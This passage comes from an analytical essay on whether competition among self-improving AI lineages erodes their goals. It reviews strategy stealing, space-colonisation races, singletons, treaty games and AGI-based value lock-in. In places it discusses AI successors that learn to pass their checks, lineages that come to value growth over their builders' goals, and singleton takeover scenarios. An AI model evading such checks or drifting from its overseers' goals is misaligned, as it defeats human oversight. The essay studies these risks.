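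The agent that accepts any successor resembles this group of mutants, because errors in its successors' goals don't count as losses. But its successors might not inherit its indifference, whereas mutants stay mutants automatically. A successor that acquired a definite goal would have a reason to protect it, and would start checking its own successors. Suppose that unchecked building lost the indifference 10% of the time, just as it loses other goals in the example. Indifferent systems would then multiply only 1.80-fold, and the moderate checkers would overtake them. Indifferent systems stay ahead only if more than about 93% of their successors inherit the indifference. Nobody knows whether that many would, so the example shows that careless builders could win, but not whether they are likely to.

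People who control resources might also reward care. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can use some of their resources to help humans or use them all to replicate. Helping slows replication in normal times. But systems in one lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so they may fail together, and humans may choose to restore those that helped them. Selection can then favour some helping, because it acts on growth compounded over good and bad times.

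The same could hold for checking. In the invented example, if a shared failure destroyed 90% of the careless line every tenth generation, while people fully restored the moderate checkers, the careless line would average about 1.59-fold growth per generation, compared with 1.86-fold for the checkers. But Lo and Zhao find that the advantage of helping can disappear if humans can't tell which systems deserve restoring or if the systems learn to restore themselves. If humans had established helpful behaviour by restricting which systems could run, it would also erode once the restrictions ended, unless humans kept rewarding it.

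### A virus that copied too carefully

Accurate copiers sometimes lose in nature. *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence* (Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues, 2018) describes a poliovirus with an unusually accurate copying enzyme. Earlier measurements had put its error rate at 20 to 30% of the ordinary virus's. When the researchers grew the two together, the accurate virus had a relative fitness of 0.78, largely because it copied itself more slowly. They then selected for speed by collecting the offspring after 4.5 hours in each round. Within 15 rounds, the mutation responsible for the accuracy had reversed in all five lineages. In lineages collected once a day, the mutation reversed only partially, and only in some.

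The researchers estimated that copying errors reduced the ordinary virus's fitness by 0.137 and the accurate virus's by 0.037, but this benefit of accuracy was too small to make up for the lost speed. When they added a drug that causes mutations, the accurate virus did relatively better, and at a high enough dose the two were equally fit. Accuracy helped more when errors were more common, which fits the post's account of two opposing pressures.

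The ordinary virus's advantage came from speed, and the evidence is against the idea that it won because its errors helped it adapt. Over 20 rounds in human cells, it gained fitness only slightly faster than the accurate virus, and in mouse cells the accurate virus gained fitness faster. The post's argument also doesn't require errors to be useful. The comparison is limited because a single enzyme sets both the speed and the accuracy of the virus's copying, whereas an AI could check one successor thoroughly and then run many exact copies of it, which would spread the work of checking across the copies.

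### Unclaimed resources and unfamiliar designs

In an appendix labeled pure speculation, the post's author conjectures that competition favors lower fidelity near "boundaries", places where unclaimed resources are within reach. A boundary can be physical, such as an empty solar system, or conceptual, such as a new class of processor or neural network. Agents near a boundary can multiply, so reckless expansion is an advantage. Where the supply of resources is fixed, the average agent can only replace itself, and recklessness helps less. The most promising new designs may also be the hardest to check, because methods that worked on older kinds of mind may fail on them. The author suspects that there will be enough new designs to keep fidelity below its maximum for a very long time.

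Plentiful resources alone don't produce this effect. In the invented example, moderate checking is the best choice for an agent with goals whether the basic growth factor is 1, 2 or 10, because the factor multiplies every option equally. The conjecture is more convincing if checking takes time. A lineage that delays for a month ends up half as large as a rival that doubled in that month, but it loses almost nothing if neither has room to expand. Delay also matters more if the first to arrive keeps what it finds, as in Hanson's race for oases.

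Unfamiliar designs could change fidelity in ways that favor either checking or not checking. Suppose that devoting 5% to checks gave a fidelity of only 0.93 for a new design, down from 0.98. Faithful successors would then multiply 1.77-fold with checks and 1.80-fold without them, so the agent would do better not to check. But the new design might also lower the fidelity of unchecked successors. If it fell to 0.80, faithful successors would multiply only 1.60-fold without checks, and the agent would do better to check.

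Simulations of spreading species give the conjecture some support. Cobben, Mitesser and Kubisch (2017), in *Evolving mutation rate advances the invasion speed of a sexual species*, simulated animals colonizing a landscape across which the temperature changed gradually. Mutation rates were heritable, and they rose while the population was spreading and fell after it had filled the landscape. When the researchers fixed the rate at a low level, the population spread more slowly.

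The rise had a different cause from the one in the post, though. Colonists needed new temperature tolerances, and mutations supplied them, along with a greater tendency to move. Accurate copying used no extra resources in the simulation. An AI lineage could search for new designs deliberately while trying to keep its goals fixed, so it might not need errors in its goals to adapt.

Other simulations suggest that even the biological effect is fragile. In *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species*, higher rates evolved under environmental change only if an unrealistically large share of mutations were beneficial, or if the gene that raised the rate was always inherited together with the mutations it caused. According to the paper, mutation rates should depend on a balance between the harm from errors and the physiological burden of preventing them, with little influence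 from the habitat. These findings agree with the post's main argument and give some reason to doubt its conjecture about boundaries.

### Three objections

Some critics expect future AI systems to store their goals in a separate component, a utility function that scores possible outcomes. Such a system could rewrite its planning and its model of the world without changing the utility function, and so keep its values without any disadvantage. The post replies that today's systems don't have this form and powerful future ones may not either. Even a system that did could lose its goal, because the utility function affects the system's behaviour only through its other components. For example, if the function scores outcomes by the number of paper clips, and a new model of the world has a different concept of a paper clip, the same function may favour different outcomes.

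This answer is strong for systems like today's, whose goals, as Salib argued, are spread across billions of parameters. It is weaker as a forecast, because a capable lineage would have good reason to redesign itself to be easier to copy. Critics also reply that a lineage would need to do most of the work of checking only once.

A second objection appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. So for any goal, there is a possible mind that has it and competes as well as any other. The post answers that such minds may be possible but not equally likely to arise, since agents with some goals may find it harder to build suitable successors. This answer succeeds because selection affects which minds become common, while the thesis is only about which minds could exist. But the answer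 doesn't indicate how strong the selection would be.

The remaining objection is based on coherence theorems, results in decision theory that are often taken to show that an agent will predictably waste resources unless its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. A careless builder might seem wasteful in this way because it lets its goals change, so it should lose to agents that protect theirs. The post's answer is that an agent can consistently value having many powerful successors of any kind, and such an agent loses nothing when their other goals change. This is the most convincing of the three answers, because the theorems require an agent's choices to be consistent but place almost no limit on what it wants.

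The reply shows that even this agent has something to check, because a successor that stopped seeking power or gave its resources to a rival would be a failure by its builder's standards. This is consistent with the post, which claims only that such agents "needn't worry as much" about their successors. In the invented example, an agent that spent 5% of its resources on testing successors for ambition and still failed 2% of the time would have no advantage over the moderate checkers.

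Testing for ambition is probably easier than testing for a particular goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that systems with almost any goal have reason to gather resources, so most errors in a successor's other goals would leave it ambitious. But most of those successors would also have reason to protect whatever goals they had acquired, so they would take care when building their own successors.

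## The view that any goal can compete and survive

Hanson's colonists win by giving up whatever slows them down, and careless builders win by skipping checks that slow their rivals. Both arguments assume that an agent's goals affect how fast it gains resources. The opposing view is that this effect can be very small if agents use strategy stealing, which means competing as their rivals do and serving their own goals later. The covariance in the Price equation would then be close to zero, and if successors were also faithful to their builders' goals, competition would hardly change the population's goals.

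### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, both players make the same kinds of move, and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method as if playing second. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

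In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to the long-run future. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each can expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the total. This argument, which he takes from Jessica Taylor, assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it, and people need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

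Strategies seem easiest to copy when the aim is to gather resources. If an unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned AI can make money the same way and use it for its own goals. But some strategies work only for widely held values. For example, an agent might prefer to deal with others who share its goals. This helps a large group more than a small one, so a majority can copy the strategy from a minority but not the reverse. The assumption that any goal can compete is therefore a limited defense against value erosion, because systems that have kept the original goals may already be rare by the time anyone relies on it.

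The assumption also requires that people can build AI that shares their goals, and Christiano thinks this is where it is most likely to fail. If every smart AI wanted paper clips, building one would help only people who wanted paper clips. For a lineage of AI systems, the equivalent requirement is that each system can easily align its successor. The careless-builder argument rests on the opposite claim, so strategy stealing cannot answer it without separate reasons to think that alignment is easy.

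One of the eleven possible failures Christiano lists is that people care about more than the distant future. If the AI invests all of its 1% of the resources and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority might even recover by taxing savers. But the loss is one-time only if the difference in spending ends. If people's resources grow 1.9-fold per generation because they keep consuming some of them, while the AI's double, the people's share falls from 99% to 88% after fifty generations and to 37% after a hundred. To avoid this decline, an agent has to postpone its consumption rather than consume a little in every generation.

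Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. A user may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve of copying it. Christiano replied that the user's instruction can be very general, such as to acquire influence and keep the user in control of it. The AI would then judge which resources were worth having, with the same knowledge as its unaligned rivals. This is a good answer as long as people are willing to delegate that much. Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to work from. He adds that a large majority would do better to stop a dangerous minority than to copy it.

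### Eudaimonians against Locusts

A blogger applied similar reasoning to space in 2012, in reply to Hanson's picture of a race that uses up the cosmic commons. The blogger imagined two civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty region at about the same time, from nearby places. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to enlarge their territory as fast as possible. The blogger argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for happiness.

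Until then, the Eudaimonians' only extra burden is the instruction to stop and do so. Any self-copying space probe needs an AI, star charts and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. The extra instruction might add one part in a billion to that, and it could be as short as an order to obey later messages. Since engines, fuel and factories probably weigh far more than the data, the blogger guessed that the instruction would slow travel by about one part in a trillion. While the Locusts went 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four days' travel at nearly light speed.

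A small handicap has limited time to build up, because space is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years are close enough to reach. If reachable resources were unlimited, even a small handicap would be fatal, because the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one.

A simple calculation shows how small the handicap has to be. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, each keeps whatever it reaches first, and space has a fixed size with a reachable radius of 10 billion light-years. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction e, they arrive first only within a sphere that extends about 10/e light-years on the side away from the Locusts.

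| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | How far their territory could extend | Their share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 1 trillion | 10 trillion light-years | almost 50% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 100 billion light-years | 46% |
| 1 part in 1 billion | 10 billion light-years | 12.5% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 1 billion light-years | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | practically nothing |

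The blogger's figure is a thousand times smaller than the handicap at which the Eudaimonians lose most of their share, so the guess could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. Chance also helps the Eudaimonians, though not enough to make up for a handicap of 1%. Uneven distances between stars and collisions with dust would make arrival times vary, so a lag of a few days would hardly affect who arrived first. This variation matters most for rivals that start in the same solar system, as AI lineages from Earth would, because the slower one has almost no initial gap to protect it.

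A civilization that copies a rival's strategy too late can also lose much of its share. With no rivals, a civilization that waits fifty years to launch loses less than two parts in a hundred million of the volume it could have reached. Christiano has this comparison in mind when he writes that our decisions change the timing of colonization by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. Delay matters much more with a rival 10 light-years away. If both travel at nearly the speed of light, a one-year delay cuts the later civilization's share from 50% to 45%, a five-year delay cuts it to 25%, and after ten years the rival's probes arrive before the later civilization's first launch.

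The blogger estimated that an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians. The amount of waste depends on how much both sides burn as they expand. Locusts would take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a tiny chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would do the same at first, since the territory they could win would be worth more than the fuel. As the universe filled up, there would be less territory left to win, so they could stop well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last oases.

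This part of the argument is less certain, because nobody knows how much speed a civilization would gain from extra fuel. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and adds less than 1% to the speed. By the figures in the table, however, a civilization that didn't use the extra energy would lose nearly everything. If more speed is always worth the fuel, the Eudaimonians must keep burning fuel to gain speed for as long as the Locusts do. They would keep their half of the territory but might use up much of what was in it.

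The blogger rejects three of Hanson's assumptions. He argues that there is not enough reachable space for the many rounds of selection that Hanson's model requires. He also argues that descendants need not vary, because computers can correct copying errors, as Bostrom also noted, and that colonists' behaviour during the race need not reveal what they will do afterwards. A reader replied that planning to change behaviour after the race would take great foresight and self-control. The blogger answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. Hanson pointed to his later account of colonists who stay behind after dropping out of the race.

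Error correction preserves a goal only if someone has written it in a form that a probe will interpret correctly. That is plausible once technology has stopped improving and every probe is a copy of one tested design, but much less so while each generation is still inventing a smarter successor. The blogger's argument therefore doesn't settle what happens to goals in that earlier period.

### Whether only a few handovers matter

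In the comments on the LessWrong post about values and competition, a critic argued that the earlier period will be too short to matter. A thousand years after the first superintelligent systems, an AI could take stars apart for energy, and the critic guessed that making sure of a successor's goals would then take about one joule. Because a successor that turned on its builder would do enormous damage, the critic argued, any sensible agent would use ten times the energy needed and check everything twice.

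The critic granted that the first checks would take a lot of effort, because an AI starting from present knowledge would have to work out most of alignment theory. But it would do this only once. Afterwards it would have its goals in a clear form, a body of theory, and a more intelligent successor to apply that theory. The critic also expected few rounds of building. An AI that can design its successor is already at least as good as the best human designers, and it has little reason to build one that isn't much smarter than itself, since it can run copies of itself for everything else. Competition could therefore act on goals in only a handful of handovers.

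The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on the number of handovers. In the earlier invented example, the moderate checkers' faithful successors were only 3% as numerous as the line that accepted any successor after fifty generations, but they would be 70% as numerous after five. A single large effort does even less harm. If designing a successor normally takes 1% of a lineage's resources, doing ten times the work once takes 10% and leaves the lineage about 9% smaller than it would have been, after which it grows as fast as its rivals.

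This assumes that the lineage can do extra checking by using more computing power. If the checks instead make the handover take ten times as long, rivals that double every generation will double nine more times in the meantime and end up 512 times as large. Some checks do slow the handover, because a builder can't always find out what a successor will do over a year without waiting a year.

The critic's other argument is that no agent with a goal in the outside world would deliberately build a pure replicator, a system that wants only to multiply. Even in a world full of competitors, a paper clip maximizer would avoid building one, just as a benevolent AI would, because a pure replicator makes no paper clips. Under pressure, such an agent might accept some damage to its goals to finish a successor quickly, but the critic thinks this would be rare. The critic allows one exception, which is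 that if people built several AIs at about the same time and one of them was already a pure replicator, that one might win.

This argument is persuasive about deliberate choices, but a system can also come to value growth through training, without anyone choosing it, as Salib's key-collecting agent came to value keys. Values can also erode without pure replicators, if each successor cares slightly more about growth than its builder did.

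The post's author answered that alignment may stay difficult even as the builders become more advanced, because the minds they want to align will advance too. There may be no easy method that works for every new design. The author imagined a neural network that has come to value paper clips and wants a better version of itself on specialized hardware. Like the AI in Salib's argument, it may be unable to identify that goal by inspecting its parameters. Tools for interpreting such networks will improve, but the networks will also change. The author wrote that a superintelligence could almost certainly align a human-sized mind in five minutes, but might not be able to do the same for another superintelligence.

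The critic accepted that different designs would need different mathematics but doubted that each would need an entirely new theory. Neither side has evidence about minds of this kind. They disagree about whether the work of checking grows faster than the ability to do it. If it doesn't, the critic is right and most of the danger lies in the first few handovers. The builders know least at that stage, so goals could change a lot before they became stable.

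### When the content of a goal is the handicap

Carlsmith thinks good values might lose even if this problem is solved and every agent can build successors that share its goals without extra effort. He separates the worker, the values that direct the work, and the thing those values protect. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are protected. Similarly, people could stop being useful as workers and still have AI systems compete on behalf of what they care about. People's weakness therefore doesn't mean their values will lose, but the values themselves may be a handicap.

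Carlsmith distinguishes this from competition that every participant would like to stop, such as an arms race. If a civilization that wants happiness and one that wants paper clips raced for the stars, they would use up resources that each would rather have left at the end. Both therefore have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology may make it easier to keep. Strategy stealing can hold even if they keep wasting resources, because neither side gains on the other.

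Locusts and their rivals have nothing to agree on. Carlsmith imagines that burning a whole galaxy gives a 1% increase in the speed of travel to the next one. The paper clip maximizer would refuse that trade, because it wants the galaxy for paper clips. The locusts would gladly accept it. Their rivals must then either burn the galaxy as well, and lose what they were competing for, or fall behind by a margin that the table above shows to be disastrous. If conquest is easy, the rivals face the same choice about weapons, which the locusts are willing to build.

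This is an exception to strategy stealing, but it depends on physics. If every civilization can get close to the maximum speed with a small part of its resources, burning the rest gains almost nothing and the 2012 argument still holds. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics and treats the 1% as an example.

Carlsmith's list of other handicaps begins with moral constraints. A paper clip maximizer may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent isn't. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which only the good agent would count as a loss in itself. The success of liberal societies over the last hundred years is some comfort, but Carlsmith points out that this is a small sample of possible political systems. The size of the handicap depends on how often ruthlessness helps. A reputation for honesty is useful to anyone who needs partners,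 so a constraint against lying could do little harm or even help, whereas refusing to make threats could be a serious disadvantage in a conflict.

Christiano gives an example of a threat that a majority can't copy. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it has far more to lose. Christiano says he has no strong view of how serious this problem is, though it could be a big one.

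Vulnerable dependents are another handicap. An AI that cares about people has to keep them alive, so a rival can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. If the AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, the rival can gain an advantage without threats by changing that person's mind. Christiano suggests that people could protect themselves by avoiding uncontrolled conversation or, in an extreme case he considers unlikely, by going into cold storage until the danger had passed. He also notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be just as easy to attack. The handicap would shrink if people could move out of their rivals' reach, but it applies directly while they all live on one planet.

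The list also includes indifference to value drift, which gives careless builders an advantage. Christiano calls drift between human generations the most obvious way in which the assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble who had very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, while one who trusted later generations to decide for themselves only had to wait. Christiano worries less about drift in future, partly because he expects machines to make most decisions, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. But it is optional only for a lineage that can stop improving and still compete.

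Finally, agents that reflect less may act sooner. An agent that never considers whether its strategy causes suffering will adopt it without delay, even if it would have been horrified on reflection. A commenter under Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which people who want to think first would be at a disadvantage. As the earlier figures showed, even a year's thought could put an agent at a serious disadvantage if a rival is nearby. In principle, strategy stealing lets an agent take the resources first and reflect afterwards. But some decisions can't wait, because once probes have left at nearly the speed of light, nobody can catch them to change their instructions.

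Carlsmith concedes that the list has a weakness, because he is free to choose the rival, and one can imagine a rival with an advantage over almost any set of values. Bad agents may also have inconvenient rules or helpless dependents. He agrees that it would be very surprising if strategy stealing worked for every possible value system. For example, an agent whose only aim was to solve a nearly impossible mathematical puzzle would have to spend its resources in ways that gained it no power. The important question is whether the rivals that actually arise will have an advantage over the values we care about. The most dangerous ones may never appear, which Carlsmith counts as a reason for hope. But he also sees a steady pressure in their direction, because an agent may gain a little by starting to value power for its own sake, even if it still values other things.

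### How much unchecked locusts would take

The same commenter disputed Carlsmith's conclusion that the best futures require limits on competition from locusts. The commenter put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%, and the expected loss from letting locusts compete freely at about 20%. The second figure assumes that almost nothing is lost if defence is easier and almost everything is lost if it isn't. The commenter argued that objects in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever gets to some resources first could protect them using a small fraction of their value, unless an attacker used far more. One reason for doubt was that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge incoming weapons, and defenders who did without them would lose much of the value of their territory.

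This is one person's rough judgment, and it doesn't account for the fact that strong defences protect whatever locusts have reached first, as well as territory that a civilization already holds. If locusts were even slightly faster over long distances, easy defence would make their gains permanent. The 20% figure is therefore reasonable only if locusts have no significant speed advantage, as claimed in the 2012 argument.

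The commenter treated deliberate destruction separately. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and an advanced civilization might be able to trigger its collapse, which physicists call vacuum decay. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. An agent with few resources could then ruin the future for all the others, and copying would not help them. The commenter thought it about 40% likely that someone could do this. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance at about 25%, combining a 10% chance through the Higgs field, as described by the standard theory of particle physics, with a 16% chance through instabilities in quantum gravity. Near-term danger looks very unlikely, since the solar system's resources would probably not be enough.

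## The view that only a singleton or binding agreements can stop the erosion

If agents that maximize expansion have an advantage, their rivals can match them only by using up what they wanted to keep. Bostrom argued in 2004 that the way to avoid this is to change what competition rewards, and that only a singleton could do so permanently.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. A large universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

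A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a permanent alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine. A machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom also counts some arrangements with no central organization as singletons. For example, all advanced cultures might come to share basic values, or a moral code might spread because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, which gives outsiders a reason to join. All these forms can solve coordination problems on a global scale.

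That ability can also sustain rules that everybody hates. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* retells Alexander's example of a world in which people must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Nobody can safely stop as long as everyone expects the others to comply.

### Why one country's rules would not be enough

Bostrom fears futures in which agents that enjoy life lose out to agents that only work. One possible remedy is to prevent the work-only agents from arising, but he thinks this can only help at the margins, because accurate copying would not stop all of them. The other, more promising remedy is to change which kind of agent does better, since fitness depends partly on laws and institutions. A government could tax mindless outsourcing and subsidize conscious minds, which would waste less than a ban because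 outsourcing is often productive. The government could also leave most unconscious agents alone. Robots that own property might even make conscious agents richer, as long as the robots didn't take over the resources those agents live on.

People who value conscious life could instead pay for it themselves, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. More productive agents might rob them or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might stop caring. And even if many people want conscious life to continue, they may all fail to contribute because each can see that one contribution hardly matters.

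A country that acts alone can also fall behind its neighbours. In an invented example, as in the earlier one, a careful lineage grows 1.8-fold per generation and a careless one doubles. The country's government taxes the careless lineage enough to slow it to 1.8-fold growth, so neither gains on the other. A neighbouring country of equal size has no such tax, and everyone there builds carelessly and doubles. After fifty generations, the first country has 0.5% of the two countries' combined resources. If its government gave the tax revenue to the careful lineage, both lineages might grow 1.9-fold, but the country would still have only about 7%.

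Selection thus now happens between countries instead of within one. Bostrom makes an exception for policies that also make a country as productive as possible, since they don't put it at a disadvantage. Otherwise, he argues, only an agency with no outside competitors can keep rewarding what competition would select against.

Alexander reaches the same conclusion. He wants to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and he thinks a superintelligent AI could do the job. The Gardener has to be outside the competition. A human ruler would still have to compete, because generals and officials can replace a ruler who neglects their interests. A superintelligent machine might not need supporters, but then people would have to give it the right values at the start, because they might have no way to correct it later.

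### Assadi's three ways out

There may be alternatives to a singleton. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, whether or not the result is good. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, and the larger populations it supported tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

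Modern countries often keep policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that countries can keep such policies only temporarily. Technology has been changing too fast for selection to produce the institutions that suit any one level of it, but if progress slows, selection will have time to do so. Selection might have enough time to shape AI lineages even without a slowdown, because their generations could be much shorter than those of human institutions.

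Assadi argues that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could form by consent, but today's international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build weapons. A world government could also form by conquest, if growth sped up in one country long before it did elsewhere. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. Even then, a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might hold out.

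Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because political units have grown from bands to nation states and international organizations. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth remains habitable.

Coordination sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and monitored one another. Sovereign powers find this harder, and Assadi draws on research on war to explain why. One reason is private information. A country may be unable to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how to prevent the retaliation. Another is the problem of commitment.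 Suppose two countries agree that one of them would win a war with 60% probability, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country can then use its added resources to demand the rest, because nothing binds it to the deal.

A strong defensive advantage makes agreement unnecessary, because groups that nobody can conquer can ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. A careful AI lineage with secure territory could also take its time building successors. But defence protects only what the lineage already holds, so faster rivals could still take everything unclaimed.

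Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each condition has an even chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 12.5%. Bringing it below 1% would require a chance of nearly 80% for each condition. The calculation ignores the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. It also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail, which defenders of strategy stealing would deny. If most goals compete equally well and successors are faithful, the future could still reflect what the first competitors wanted.

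### How an institution could keep its goals

A singleton whose own goals drift would not prevent erosion for long. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost all the work that humans do, would make stable goals feasible. They argue that an institution built on AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if the world's main powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

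Assadi, who draws on their work, explains that human institutions preserve values less well because people die, their successors disagree with them, and writing always loses some of what its authors meant. AGI systems need not age, and error correction could preserve a very detailed record of their values. If a system's goals drifted, its operators could reset it to an earlier state.

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this might work. The founders write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. They give the AGI the power to enforce it and store copies of its parameters in several places. Whenever later systems take over the work and learn from experience, the founders or their institution reload the original AGI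 to check that the newer systems still have the same goal.

Comparing each successor with the original prevents small errors from adding up. Suppose each system can lose 1% of its builder's goals without anyone noticing. If each builder checks only its own successor, a lineage could lose about 40% over fifty generations. If the stored original checks every successor with the same sensitivity, no successor that passes can have lost more than about 1%.

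The weak point is the original's ability to judge. A successor may be far more capable, use concepts the original lacks, or have learned to pass the test. The original may also misapply the constitution to situations nobody foresaw. Finnveden and his co-authors make a good case that information about goals can survive for very long periods, but it is less clear that an old system could recognize those goals in a much more advanced one.

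According to Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks some organization will probably use AGI to take over the world and lock in its own values. In Hanson's summary, the values last because the minds that hold them are immortal. But an immortal mind can still change as it learns, so stored copies and repeated checks matter more than long life for preserving values.

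Lock-in is the state in which some set of values stays in control for a very long time. It can preserve bad values as easily as good ones. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists three conditions an action must meet to matter in the very long run: its effects could easily have failed to happen, they last for a large part of civilization's future, and they predictably change the expected value of that future. An AGI-based institution could meet the first two conditions, but whether it would make the future better depends on who founds it and what they write into it.

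### An invented treaty game

A treaty between competing builders would demand less than a world government. In an invented game, two lineages divide 100 units of resources, and each can either check its successors or hurry. If both check, each gets 50 units and its successors keep all its goals. If both hurry, each still gets 50 units, but its successors keep only 60% of its goals, so the resources are worth 30 to it. If only one hurries, it gets 90 units, worth 54 to it, and the other gets 10.

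| Value to a lineage | Rival checks | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It checks | 50 | 10 |
| It hurries | 54 | 30 |

Each lineage does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 30, although both would prefer 50. A lineage that promises to check without a matching promise from its rival risks ending up with 10.

Now suppose a treaty penalizes hurrying. If the expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of detection) is above 4, neither lineage gains by hurrying while the other checks. With a penalty of 20, inspectors would need to catch more than one violation in five. Starting such a treaty is harder than sustaining it, because a lineage whose rival is already hurrying gains 20 by hurrying too. An expected penalty of 10 would sustain mutual checking, but if both lineages were already hurrying, neither would gain by slowing down first.

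If the lineages faced the same choice every generation, with equal resources each time, they might not need an outside enforcer. A lineage that hurried would gain 4 once, and then lose 20 in every later generation if its rival responded by hurrying from then on. But a lineage that has taken 90% of the resources may have little to fear from a rival with 10%. This is the commitment problem again, and it makes the early rounds the most dangerous.

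An expansion-maximizer measures its payoff in resources, whatever else its successors value. If its rival checks, it gets 90 by hurrying and 50 by checking, so only an expected penalty above 40 would deter it. It has no reason of its own to sign the treaty, because it gets 50 whether both check or both hurry. A moderately strong treaty could even help it. If the expected penalty were 30, a rival with other goals would obey and get 10, while the expansion-maximizer would hurry and get 90, or 60 after the penalty.

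These results depend on how much a lineage can take by hurrying alone. If it could take only 80 units, they would be worth 48 to it, and two lineages that cared about their goals could keep checking without any penalty. An expansion-maximizer would still hurry, because 80 is more than 50. Agreements therefore work best among lineages that still have something to lose from bad copying, which is a reason to make agreements early.

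### Competition inside the singleton

A singleton has no outside rivals, but agents inside it can still compete to influence it. Bostrom says it would therefore have to regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise. Besides using taxes and subsidies, it might forbid creating the most dangerous kinds of agent. It could still allow experiments, because it could intervene later if one turned out badly.

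That last step requires it to notice the problem in time and still be able to act. Democratic control would be especially vulnerable if citizens could copy themselves. If each copy could vote and nobody else multiplied, a group with 1% of the votes would have a majority after doubling seven times. The constitution would have to limit copying or the votes of copies, and prevent the groups it restrained from repealing that limit.

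Carlsmith doubts that anyone could control selection so completely. Selection operates at many levels, and a singleton would have to foresee conflicts within its own institutions, respond to unexpected events, and prevent harmful drift without stopping all learning and growth. This objection is strong against any fixed set of rules but weaker against a singleton that only needs to keep some resources for its original goals, since it could tolerate a lot of change elsewhere.

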